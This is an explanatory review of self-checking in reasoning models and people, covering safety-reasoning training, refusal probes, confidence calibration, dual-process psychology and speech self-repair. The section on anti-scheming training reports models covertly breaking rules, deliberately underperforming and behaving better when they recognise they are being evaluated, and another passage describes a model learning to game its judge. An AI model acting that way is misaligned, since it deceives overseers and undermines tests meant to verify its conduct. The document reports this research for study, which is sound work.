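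The model's own replies are better evidence because a different judge, Llama Guard, graded them. On disguised harmful requests, the original model gave harmful replies 44.4 percent of the time, the model trained on safe examples 18.4 percent, and the model trained on reviews 6.8 percent. The model trained on reviews also answered slightly more of the harmless requests than the other two. Training seems to work better when the reviews include reasons and cover the model's own answers. Training on verdicts alone left 22.4 percent of replies harmful, and two smaller models did worse when they learned from reviews of each other's answers than from reviews of their own.

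Training on reviews also made the model check itself more often without being asked. In one test, the share of chains of thought in which the model examined the safety of its own reply rose from 16 to 50 percent. Nearly all the replies that followed such a check were safe. But judging from the totals, replies without a written check also improved, from about 17 percent safe to 58 percent, so written checks can explain only part of the gain.

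### Whether the reasoning changes the decision

Whether a model refuses or complies may be determined before it writes anything about the rules. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes on the activations of four open-weight models at the first token of the chain of thought. The probes predicted, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, whether the final reply would be a refusal. This was measured separately for harmful and harmless prompts, so the probes weren't just detecting whether a prompt was harmful.

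An early decision isn't necessarily a bad one, since many requests are easy to classify. Comparing decisions with and without reasoning is a better test of what the reasoning contributes. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 replies to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without, and recorded whether the majority in each set answered or refused. The majority decision stayed the same for 70 to 97 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Where it changed, reasoning generally made three of the models more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and made GPT-OSS-20B less willing to answer either. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

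The chains of thought often made the decision look more open than it was. Some switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. In about 74 percent of these switches, the decision was already settled, meaning that at least 95 of 100 replies sampled from that point went the same way.

These results don't contradict OpenAI's figures for o1. Ri and colleagues compared each model with reasoning on and off, so their test measures what reasoning adds when the model answers. Training on policies could also improve the decision a model reaches before it starts to write, through the unwritten reasoning that stronger models do more of. The test would miss that benefit because the benefit would appear in both conditions.

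### Tests that a model may recognise

Developers have also used deliberative alignment to reduce covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, report the results in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the share of cases with covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

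The models' chains of thought often showed that they recognised they were being evaluated. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, which became more common when the models were less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising tests, and the models might behave worse in real use.

The same doubt applies to newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still describes reasoning as how models follow OpenAI's policies. It reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refuses fewer harmless ones. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI warns that models' awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment tests can show, and that a model with no failures in a test may still fail elsewhere.

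Anthropic now writes its principles mainly for Claude to read, in *Claude's Constitution*, and admits there that Claude may not always live up to them. Its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution in an automated audit. This score measures conduct as a whole, so it can't show how much of that conduct comes from reviewing drafts.

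### Why rules are harder to verify than sums

Someone has to judge whether a reply is harmful, since there is no answer key as there is for a sum, and reasonable people disagree. Their ratings also depend heavily on the instructions they are given, as Anthropic's early work shows. Its raters at first rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", because these were harmless. For Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues told raters to prefer a reply that explained its objection. Under the new instructions, a model trained to be harmless no longer looked much better than one trained only to be helpful. OpenAI similarly cautions against comparing scores across its system cards, because its policies and graders change.

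Rules also make it harder to choose among several replies. A system can group solutions to a math problem by their final answer and pick the most common one, but two safe replies may have little in common. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) point out in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that many of the methods that work in mathematics therefore can't be used. They trained small models by a form of deliberative alignment, with larger reasoning models as teachers, and sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt. Often most of the eight were safe even when a single attempt had failed.

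Picking the reply that the model was most certain of raised the rate of harmful replies by 46 to 87 percent on three tests. The rate fell by 28 to 35 percent when the researchers instead picked the reply whose activations differed most from those of the original model, before its safety training. This suggests that the unsafe replies came from tendencies the training hadn't removed. Picking replies this way also lowered scores by about 8 percent on mathematics and about 11 percent on general knowledge.

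Since there is no answer key, the judge is usually another language model, which may make the same mistakes as the model it judges. In deliberative alignment, one judge both filters the training examples and helps set the rewards. If it misinterprets a rule, the error can affect both stages, and the model may learn to get high scores from the judge instead of following the rule.

### Honesty about confidence

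One rule of conduct is easier to score: a model shouldn't sound more or less certain than it is. If it gives the same answer nearly every time it is asked, researchers can treat its internal confidence as high, whether or not the answer is right. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, use this to train models to state their confidence honestly:

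1. The model writes several answers to a question and gives a confidence score for each sentence.
2. The system estimates the model's internal confidence in each sentence from how well it agrees with other sampled answers.
3. It calculates $F$, the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close to the internal confidence.
4. The model predicts that share without seeing it. Its prediction is $\hat F$.
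5. The system scores the prediction as $Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2$.

As in GRPO, an answer gets an advantage in training if its confidence scores are more honest than the group's average. The researchers multiply the honesty part of this advantage by $1 + Z$, so the model learns most from answers that were honest and whose honesty it judged correctly. They don't apply the multiplier to below-average answers.

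If three of an answer's four sentences have honest scores, $F = 0.75$. The multiplier is then 2 if the model predicts 0.75, and still 1.75 if it predicts 0.25. Much of the effect may therefore come from giving honest answers more weight in general. The main comparison can't separate this from the effect of good self-judgement, because it is with standard reinforcement learning, which has no multiplier.

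The table gives average results on ten sets of questions. The honesty score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means stated confidence always matches internal confidence.

| Model and training | Honesty of confidence | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.60 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41 |
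| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 55 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59 |
| Qwen3-8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57 |

Both models learned from only 2,000 factual questions, yet the improvement carried over to mathematics and other subjects. They also beat GPT-5, which scored 0.61, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.70. The training included a separate reward for correct answers, which probably explains why accuracy rose as well.

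In a final step, another model replaces the numbers in the draft with words such as "probably". Human judges preferred the result to that of an earlier method about 96 percent of the time.

A model can report its confidence honestly and still mislead a user. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, it would be honest by this measure to say it is sure. Liu and colleagues warn that better self-assessment does not replace verifying the answer.

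## How do people check their own answers?

Psychologists distinguish monitoring, which is judging one's own thinking, from control, which is acting on that judgement by stopping, continuing or changing course. The distinction comes from memory research. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) describe two levels of thought. At the object level, a person does the task, such as searching memory for the capital of Finland. At the meta-level, the person keeps track of the search (monitoring) and directs it (control).

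### Deciding whether to give an answer

In their account, a person who hears a factual question goes through several steps before replying:

1. The person gets a quick feeling of whether they know the answer, and searches memory only if that feeling is strong enough.
2. If a possible answer comes to mind, the person compares their confidence in it with a threshold, and gives the answer if their confidence is high enough.
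3. Otherwise the person may keep searching, depending on how much the answer is worth to them.
4. If nothing better turns up, the person may lower the threshold and give the first answer after all.

The threshold seems partly separate from memory. People give more wrong answers after taking marijuana and fewer at high altitude on Mount Everest, but neither changes how often they recall the right answer.

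Monitoring can be badly wrong. In one experiment, Nelson and a colleague told students to study each item until they were sure they would remember it. The students later recalled only 49 percent of the items.

People can also be overconfident in general and still know which of their answers are the shakiest. Nelson and Narens measure this second ability with a statistic called gamma. It uses every pair of answers in which one is right, the other is wrong, and the person is more confident in one than the other:

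$$G = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs in which the person was more confident in the right answer, and $D$ is the number in which they were more confident in the wrong one. Suppose half of a student's answers are right, and the student gives 90 percent confidence to every right answer and 80 percent to every wrong one. Gamma is then 1, the highest possible value, even though the student's average confidence is 35 points too high. The student could tell from these ratings which answers to recheck, but might see no need to, because even the lowest rating is 80 percent.

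### The bat and the ball

Dual-process theories divide thinking into two types. Type 1, or System 1, thinking is fast and takes little effort, like recognising a face. Type 2, or System 2, thinking is slower and takes concentration, like working out a square root by hand. In the best-known version, Type 1 thinking produces an answer, and Type 2 thinking sometimes corrects it.

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, illustrates this with the bat-and-ball problem from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the two cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. At the tempting price of 10 cents for the ball, the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs $x$ dollars, the bat costs $x + 1.00$, so

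$$x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10$$

and $x$ is 0.05, or 5 cents. Checking takes a few seconds, since a person only has to add the two prices. Frederick found that catching the error nearly amounts to solving the problem, because almost everyone who doesn't answer 10 cents answers 5.

Frederick gave this problem and the test's two others to 3,428 people, mostly university students. A third of them got all three wrong, and 17 percent got all three right. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fewer than half got all three right.

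People who solve the problem often seem to have rejected the tempting answer first. Some had crossed out 10 cents and written 5, but nobody had done the reverse. People who answered 10 cents estimated that 92 percent of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents estimated 62 percent, presumably because the second group had noticed the trap. People also did much better on a similar problem in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more, because no answer comes to mind immediately and they have to calculate.

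This evidence doesn't show how often people correct themselves. Frederick gives no count of the crossed-out answers, and someone who thought of 5 cents immediately would have had nothing to cross out.

### The feeling of rightness

If people check only some of their answers, they need a way to choose which ones. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) describe a possible cue, the "feeling of rightness", which is how right the first solution feels when it comes to mind. To study it, researchers ask people to answer a problem quickly and rate how right their answer feels. People then see the problem again and can take as long as they like to give a final answer.

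When Thompson and colleagues used this two-response method in 2011, participants spent little time reconsidering and rarely changed their answers. *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness*, by Wang and Thompson, reports that in this and later studies, people who felt surer of their first answer spent less time rethinking it and were less likely to change it. The result held for several kinds of reasoning problem.

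People therefore seem to use this feeling to decide whether to rethink an answer. It misleads them when a wrong answer feels right, as 10 cents does to many people. The link between the feeling and rethinking is also a correlation, so some of it may arise because easy problems both feel right and need little rethinking.

### People who are right immediately

The two-response method can also show whether people who end up right began with the wrong answer. The 2011 study left some doubt about this because participants might have thought carefully before giving their "quick" answer. In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) ran four experiments with 419 people that made it harder to think carefully before the first answer.

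One kind of problem described a group of 995 engineers and 5 boxers, said that a person drawn from it was strong, and asked whether that person was more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. The description suggests a boxer, but there are 199 engineers for every boxer. Even if every boxer is strong, an engineer is more likely as long as more than one engineer in 199 is strong. The other kind of problem asked whether a conclusion follows logically, such as "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because things other than flowers also need water.

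In the first experiment, Bago and De Neys only told people to answer quickly. In the second they set a limit of three seconds, which was about how long other people took to read the question and click on an answer. In the third, people had to remember a pattern of dots while giving their first answer, which was meant to use up the attention that careful thinking needs. The fourth combined the time limit with the dots.

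The table gives the average percentage of answers that followed each pattern on problems where the tempting answer was wrong.

| First and final answer | Engineers and boxers | Logical conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 30.0 | 42.3 |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1 | 6.0 |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7 | 48.1 |

When the final answer was right, the first answer had already been right 75 percent of the time on the engineers-and-boxers problems and 88 percent on the logical ones. The time limit and the dots didn't make this pattern less common. Rethinking corrected only about 15 percent of wrong first answers on the engineers-and-boxers problems and 11 percent on the logical ones. It also changed about 10 and 8 percent of right first answers, respectively, to wrong ones.

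Some of the right first answers must have been lucky guesses, because each problem had only two options. Bago and De Neys argue that guessing can't explain the overall pattern, since people did much better on control problems, where the tempting answer was right, and tended to respond the same way from one problem to the next. The control problems also allow a rough estimate of the most that luck could explain. About 23 percent of first answers to the logical control problems were wrong. If all those errors were guesses, about as many right answers were lucky guesses. Guessing at that rate could account for up to half of the right first answers on the harder logical problems. For the problems about engineers and boxers, the same calculation gives about a quarter.

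Bago and De Neys conclude that Type 1 thinking can produce the logical answer as well as the tempting one, and that the stronger intuition usually determines the answer. Their problems needed no arithmetic, so the result may not apply to the bat-and-ball problem. A similar pattern appears with trick questions, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, when the ark was Noah's. Some people avoid the trap even under time pressure.

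### Sensing a conflict without resolving it

People who give the tempting wrong answer often show signs of doubt. Researchers test for this by comparing a problem like the one above with a control version that has 995 boxers and 5 engineers, so that the description and the numbers both suggest a boxer. Bago and De Neys review several studies in which people who got the conflicting version wrong took longer over it than over the control and were less confident afterwards. Brain scans showed more activity in areas linked to detecting conflict.

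Logic can also interfere when people aren't trying to use it. Handley and colleagues asked people to judge only whether a conclusion was believable. Participants were slower and made more mistakes when the conclusion's believability conflicted with its logical validity.

In *Fast and slow thinking*, Bago, Frey and colleagues recorded electrical activity from people's brains as they solved similar problems, and report evidence that this sensitivity to conflict arises early. Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015) propose a model in which detecting such a conflict triggers careful thinking.

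Sensing a conflict often isn't enough, however, because a person may still not know which answer is right. In the experiments by Bago and De Neys, only 40 percent of final answers to the conflicting engineers-and-boxers problems were right, even though people had unlimited time. People also weigh whether a correction is worth the effort. They correct more errors when they get a reward or learn that their answer was wrong, and fewer when correcting has a cost.

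Other researchers dispute the evidence for conflict detection. Most of the studies compare averages, which may be a weakness, because a minority who noticed the conflict could raise the average response time even if the rest noticed nothing.

### Are there really two types of thinking?

Some psychologists, including Gigerenzer, Kruglanski and Osman, argue that a single process can explain these results. Evans and Stanovich (2013) accept some of the criticisms but reply that most are aimed at a whole class of theories instead of any particular one. They argue that experiments, studies of individual differences and brain research all support the distinction between two types of thinking.

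The theory is hard to test because it specifies only that Type 1 thinking is faster than Type 2, not how fast either one is. A defender can always attribute a right answer given within three seconds to very quick Type 2 thinking. The two-response results are strong evidence against the claim that people normally reach the right answer to these problems by correcting a wrong one, but they don't settle whether there are two types of thinking.

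### Catching a mistake before saying it

Researchers can also observe checking in speech, because speakers often correct themselves aloud. Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, analysed 959 corrections by 53 Dutch speakers describing patterns of coloured dots. In a typical correction, translated into English, the speaker says "Go from left again to, uh..., from pink again to blue."

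Levelt argues that people check their own speech with the same system they use to understand others:

1. The speaker decides what to say.
2. The speaker finds the words and plans their sounds, which produces inner speech.
3. The speaker listens to this inner speech, and then to the words spoken aloud.
4. If either one differs from the intended message or breaks a rule of the language, the speaker stops and repairs it.

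When speakers hesitate or repeat a word, as in "a red, red node", they may sometimes be fixing an error before they say it. But they might also hesitate for other reasons.

Timing gives better evidence for an inner check. Gauvin and Hartsuiker (2020) report in *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* that a speaker would need about 350 to 400 milliseconds to hear an error, recognise it and stop talking. Many speakers stop much sooner, most often about 140 milliseconds after the error begins, so they must have started to detect the error before saying it. For example, one speaker said only "v-" before switching to "horizontal".

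Experiments on taboo words support the same conclusion. Motley and colleagues used a task that leads people to swap the first sounds of two words by accident. Swapping them produces a taboo word in "tool kits" but a harmless phrase in "tool carts". People made fewer taboo slips, but their skin also showed signs of emotional arousal when they correctly said pairs that could have produced one. This suggests that they had formed the taboo word internally and stopped it, rather than simply being less likely to form it.

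People correct more of their errors in speech than in the reasoning experiments. In collections of everyday slips, speakers corrected 70 to 80 percent of sound errors and 50 to 63 percent of wrong words. One likely reason is that speakers usually know what they meant to say and can compare their words with it, while someone solving a problem doesn't yet know the answer.

Gauvin and Hartsuiker think Levelt was right about inner monitoring but probably wrong about how it works. If people check their own speech by listening to it, anything that impairs their understanding of speech should also impair their checking. But one woman who had lost almost all ability to understand speech still corrected many of her own sound errors, though she ignored errors in meaning. Other patients could catch errors in someone else's speech but not in their own. An alternative theory is that the brain detects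 an error when two candidate words or sounds are both strongly active and compete.

### Judging one's own arguments

Healthy speakers also notice more errors in other people's speech than in their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, found a similar difference in how people judge arguments. They asked 237 people to solve five logic problems, each with five options, and explain their answers. The participants then saw each problem again with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from someone else, and could change their own answer.

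For one problem, the researchers secretly presented participants' own answers and explanations as another person's, and told them they had given a different answer. About half of the participants later said they had noticed the swap. The rest rejected 56 percent of their own arguments, including 66 percent of those for wrong answers and 41 percent of those for right ones.

In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick answer before writing their argument. Writing it did little to help them find errors. On the problem that the researchers later swapped, people changed 13 percent of their right answers and 17 percent of their wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who missed the swap later judged their own arguments, believing they were someone else's, and rejected 43 percent of the arguments for right answers and 69 percent of those for wrong ones.

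These figures don't isolate the effect of thinking that an argument is someone else's. The swap also made people believe they had given a different answer, and some may have just stuck with it. For people who had really been wrong, that different answer was the right one, which could have helped them see the flaw in their argument. Trouche and colleagues think that disagreeing with a conclusion is what makes people examine an argument closely. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* notes that the people who noticed the swap, whose results the researchers left out, tended to be the better reasoners, so some of the rest may not have been paying much attention.

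Trouche and colleagues explain the result with a theory from Mercier and Sperber's *Why do humans reason?*, which argues that the main function of reasoning is to produce arguments for other people and to evaluate theirs. A person can start a discussion with a weak argument because the listener will point out what needs work, but someone reasoning alone doesn't get those objections.

### Changing answers in exams

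People can also be too reluctant to change an answer they doubt. *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005) shows that "stick with your first answer" is usually bad advice for multiple-choice exams, although many students believe it. In a later account of the research, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues say they examined 1,561 psychology students' exam papers for signs of changed answers. Of 3,291 changes, 51 percent went from wrong to right, 25 percent from right to wrong and 23 percent from one wrong answer to another. The net gain was about 860 right answers, or roughly half a question per student.

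An earlier review of 33 studies also found none in which changing answers hurt test takers overall. The Learning Scientists' *To Revise Your First Answer On A Multiple-Choice Test, Or Not* reports that Merry and colleagues found the same pattern in 157 physiology and biology exams.

The gain from changing answers depends on students' ability to tell which ones are doubtful. About three quarters of the answers they changed in the psychology exams were originally wrong, so these results don't mean that students should change answers at random.

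Yet about three in four students expect changing an answer to lower their score. Wirtz and colleagues think this is because people regret changing a right answer more than keeping a wrong one, and so remember it better. They tested this by giving students difficult questions from university entrance exams. When unsure, students could mark two answers and say which had been their first instinct. Sticking with the first instinct led to more wrong answers than switching, but the students remembered the opposite. In another experiment, people watched a game-show contestant who either always stuck with a first answer or always switched. Both strategies gave the same number of right answers, but viewers remembered sticking as more helpful.

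Students may do better if they record their doubts during the exam. The Conversation's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam?* describes an experiment in which students marked each answer in a real exam as "known" or "guess". Most of their changes led to a right answer. On the questions they were least sure about, more than half of the answers they kept were wrong.

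## Do models check themselves in the way people do?

Reasoning models tend to produce longer chains of thought on problems that take people longer. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave people and models seven kinds of problem: arithmetic in figures and in words, syllogisms, consistency judgements, questions about how things relate, everyday judgements about causes, and ARC puzzles. An ARC puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then applies it to a new grid. The researchers timed people's responses but counted the models' tokens, because a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on the amount of reasoning it does (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*).

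For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between the number of tokens in its reasoning chain and people's response times averaged 0.57 within a task, which means that chain length accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.97, but this is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven averages. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and ARC took the most.

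These figures measure total effort, and checking is only part of that. Adding three numbers takes more work than adding two, whether or not anyone checks the sum.

### The dispute over the correlation

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026), Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues object that the argument assumes a causal link nobody has shown. They changed the reasoning-effort setting of gpt-oss-120b and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long chains of reasoning for problems as easy as 2 + 2. They suspect it had simply learned to write a lot.

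Two other critics published letters. Hu argued that a chain of thought may help a model produce its next words without representing the computation behind its answer. Dujmović argued that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism, since a bird and a car both take longer to travel farther but only the bird moves by flapping its wings.

De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is worth explaining even if the mechanisms differ. They think people and models may divide their effort in similarly sensible ways while using different steps. In their view, the length of a chain of thought can reflect how hard a problem is even if the chain doesn't accurately describe the model's computation. MIT News reports that they expect the real computation to happen in an abstract form, since chains often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right.

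In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested whether the match depends on the effort setting. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven tasks. The correlation across tasks was about 0.89 at all three levels, and the correlations within tasks hardly changed. Hu and Wang conclude that the models learn in training how to divide their effort among problems, and that the setting only limits how much they can write.

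The evidence for this is weak because the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, chains were about equally long at low and high effort. Hu and Wang say that an unchanged match is uninformative if the setting doesn't change the length, and their statistical tests were inconclusive. The setting has a much larger effect in some other models. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, GPT-5's estimated reasoning cost rose nearly 30-fold from minimal to low effort and more than 100-fold from minimal to medium. Repeating the experiment on such a model would be a stronger test.

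Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are more informative. They compared easier and harder versions of the same kind of sum, such as sums with and without carrying. The average reasoning chain was longer for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. This is evidence that how much the models write depends on the problem. It doesn't show that they solve sums as people do, because a harder sum needs more steps by almost any method.

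Researchers still disagree about how models reach their answers. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suggests that models approximately retrieve answers from what they learned in training, and that the chain of thought is like mumbling to jog one's memory. But Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons as a human would. If Kambhampati is right, a passage that reads like a check may help a model without testing anything. The experiments on decorative steps support this for some passages, but models also recover from inserted errors in ways that are hard to explain if the words don't matter.

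### Long attempts that fail

People and models can spend more effort on the same problems but differ in when they persist. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed data released by de Varda and colleagues to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem. The main test used 400 ARC puzzles, with 4,091 attempts by people and 1,637 by six reasoning models whose weights anyone can download.

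A simple average of all attempts would be misleading. Suppose ten people try an easy puzzle, and eight solve it in 60 seconds each while two fail after 50. Ten people then try a hard puzzle, and two solve it in 120 seconds each while eight fail after 100. Success takes longer than failure on each puzzle, but across both puzzles successful attempts average 72 seconds and failed ones 90, because most failures come from the hard puzzle.

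Wang avoids this problem with a method called fixed effects, which gives every puzzle its own baseline:

$$\log t = \alpha + \beta c + \beta_{\text{model}}\,(c \times m) + \delta_{\text{agent}} + \gamma_{\text{puzzle}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $t$ is the time or the number of tokens, $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $m$ is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The terms $\gamma_{\text{puzzle}}$ and $\delta_{\text{agent}}$ allow for long puzzles and for models that write a lot, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. $\beta$ measures how much longer people's successful attempts are than their failed ones, and $\beta_{\text{model}}$ measures how far models differ from people in this respect.

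On the ARC puzzles, $\beta_{\text{model}}$ was −0.66, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Wang also analysed people and models separately on these puzzles and two other tasks. The table gives those results as percentages.

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | Successes 27% longer | Failures 31% longer |
| Everyday judgements | Successes 11% longer | Failures 39% longer |
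| Questions about relations | Successes 52% longer | Successes 36% longer |

People's times on the ARC puzzles fit the idea that some of them give up early while others work hard and still fail. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter involved a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter 79. But people's times include filling in the grid, whereas the models' token counts leave out the final answer. Adjusting for the number of changes cut the time difference between people's successes and failures by about half.

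The other two tasks give weaker support. The result for people on everyday judgements could be due to chance. On the questions about relations, the models' successes were longer when Wang analysed the models alone, but their failures were longer when Wang analysed them together with people, using shared baselines. Each model made only five to eight mistakes on that task, so both results are weak evidence.

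Wang had only one attempt by each model at each problem, so the comparison is between a model that solved a puzzle and a different model that failed it. It can't show that a given model writes more when it is failing. The data also don't identify individual people, and a careful person may both take longer and succeed more often, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody gave up. The models answered only about 15 percent of the scored ARC attempts correctly. Hu and Wang left ARC out of their own study because other researchers had argued that it depends on visual and spatial assumptions.

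All six models have downloadable weights. There is a hint of the same pattern in closed models. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* tested models on exam questions about mouth and jaw surgery, and OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds when it was wrong and 2.0 when it was right. The comparison didn't control for difficulty, so harder questions could explain the gap.

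Wang explains the difference between people and models in terms of the value of further work. It makes sense to continue when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] > \kappa$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the expected value of stopping now with the best available answer, $V(s_{t+1})$ is the expected value after one more step, and $\kappa$ is the cost of that step. Suppose solving a puzzle is worth $1 to someone, and another minute would raise their chance of success from 20 to 25 percent. The minute is worth 5 cents, so they should stop if they value their time more than that. A model rewarded only for being correct has little reason to learn to stop. This explanation is plausible but untested. Wang proposes giving the same model different token limits at random, which would show whether the extra reasoning raises its chance of success.

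### How often each monitors its progress

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared the content of people's and models' reasoning, which can't be inferred from how long an attempt takes. People recruited online thought aloud while solving problems from a set of 30, which produced 1,346 transcripts. Fifteen models each wrote one chain of thought for every problem in the set. Ten were story problems with a definite answer, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended case analyses.

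GPT-4.1 scored every transcript on 28 features of reasoning, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). The table gives average scores, adjusted for length, for three features related to checking.

| Feature | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a step | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Going back to an earlier step | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

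Models checked more than people when their answers were right and less when their answers were wrong. Checking may have helped them succeed, but a correct solution may be easier to check. The scores probably understate how much people check, because people who think aloud tend to leave out well-practised steps.

The result is compatible with Wang's finding that failed chains on ARC puzzles contain more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful chains of the same length. Those words express hesitation, and a model can write them repeatedly without testing a step.

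The models checked steps and judged their progress much less on open-ended problems than on story problems, while people did so about equally on both. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to check from training with verifiable rewards, and therefore do it mainly when an answer can be recalculated. The training methods described earlier make this explanation likely, but the study didn't compare models with and without such training.

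People also scored higher than models for self-awareness, which the researchers define as assessing one's own knowledge and abilities. People spent more of their reasoning on this when they were wrong, for example by saying they were bad at this type of problem. Some of the difference between people and models probably has nothing to do with monitoring. One problem asked participants to imagine feeling hurt by a friend who was slow to answer texts. When a person said that prompt replies mattered to them, GPT-4.1 classified the remark as self-awareness, although it describes their feelings and not the quality of their reasoning.

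### What starts a check and what ends it

A weak feeling of rightness seems to prompt people to rethink an answer, as do higher stakes. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which people took longer and answered more accurately when they had an incentive to do so. Models also express more doubt after researchers insert an error, but there is little evidence that a drop in confidence prompts them to check. In Theron's experiment, the models' stated confidence barely fell when they made a mistake, so saying that models have a feeling of rightness is only an analogy. Li and colleagues found direct evidence that the kind of problem affects checking differently in people and models.

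People seem able to stop sensibly even when a question has no answer, though weaknesses in Wang's data limit the direct evidence for this. In the experiment with incentives, some questions left out information needed to answer them. People usually recognised these and declined to answer, and they spent about as long on them as on the answerable ones. Models adjust their effort less reliably. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that R1 writes more on complex tasks but still sometimes overthinks simple ones.

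### When the first answer was already right

People and models look alike if one compares only their first and final answers. In Bago and De Neys's experiments, people whose final answer was right had usually been right from the start. In *First Try Matters*, stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer preserved about 95 percent of its accuracy.

The resemblance is only an analogy because people and models give their first answers at very different stages. Bago and De Neys gave people about three seconds, but a model may write thousands of tokens before its first candidate answer. A model's answer without a chain of thought is a closer match for a three-second answer. In an earlier experiment, five models averaged 27 percent accuracy without a chain of thought and 69 percent with one. Even if the models kept every right answer when they used a chain, only about 39 percent of their final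 right answers could have been right immediately. By this comparison, models depend more on extended reasoning than the people did, though the models' problems were different and probably harder.

### Leniency and outside views

Both people and models can be too easy on their own work. Many people rejected their own arguments when they thought someone else had written them, and models in *Self-Correction Bench* often left errors in their own replies but corrected the same errors in a user's message. The evidence for each is reasonably good, but the comparison is an analogy, because none of these experiments gave people and models the same drafts to judge.

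The causes may also differ. Mercier and Sperber trace people's leniency to the purpose of reasoning, while the models' blind spot seems to depend on the examples they learned from.

A person can get an independent view by asking someone else, and an AI system can get one from another model or a tool. It is harder to compare how independent these reviewers are in practice. The nine models in Kohli's study were equivalent to only about two independent votes, but the study has no matching figure for a group of human reviewers.

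A reviewer may also have more trouble spotting bad reasoning in a model's work than in a person's, because a model can be wrong and still write fluent, orderly prose. Li and colleagues found that people's reasoning scored 1.02 for coherence when their answers were wrong and 1.81 when they were right. For models the difference was only 0.18.

### What a model can do and a person can't

A person who tries a problem a second time usually remembers the first attempt. An AI system can make 64 separate attempts at the same question, none with access to the others, which is why majority voting is useful. But the attempts aren't fully independent, because the same weights produce all of them.

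A model can also review a draft with no memory of writing it. The AI system only has to open a new session and leave out the earlier conversation. Trouche and colleagues had to deceive their participants to create something similar in people. A writer who puts a draft away for a few weeks will probably still remember some of it.

Forgetting how it reached an answer may help a model less than one would expect, since Claude Opus 4.6 gained little from reviewing its own work in a new session. A new session removes the reasoning that led to an error, but the model still has the same gaps in its knowledge.
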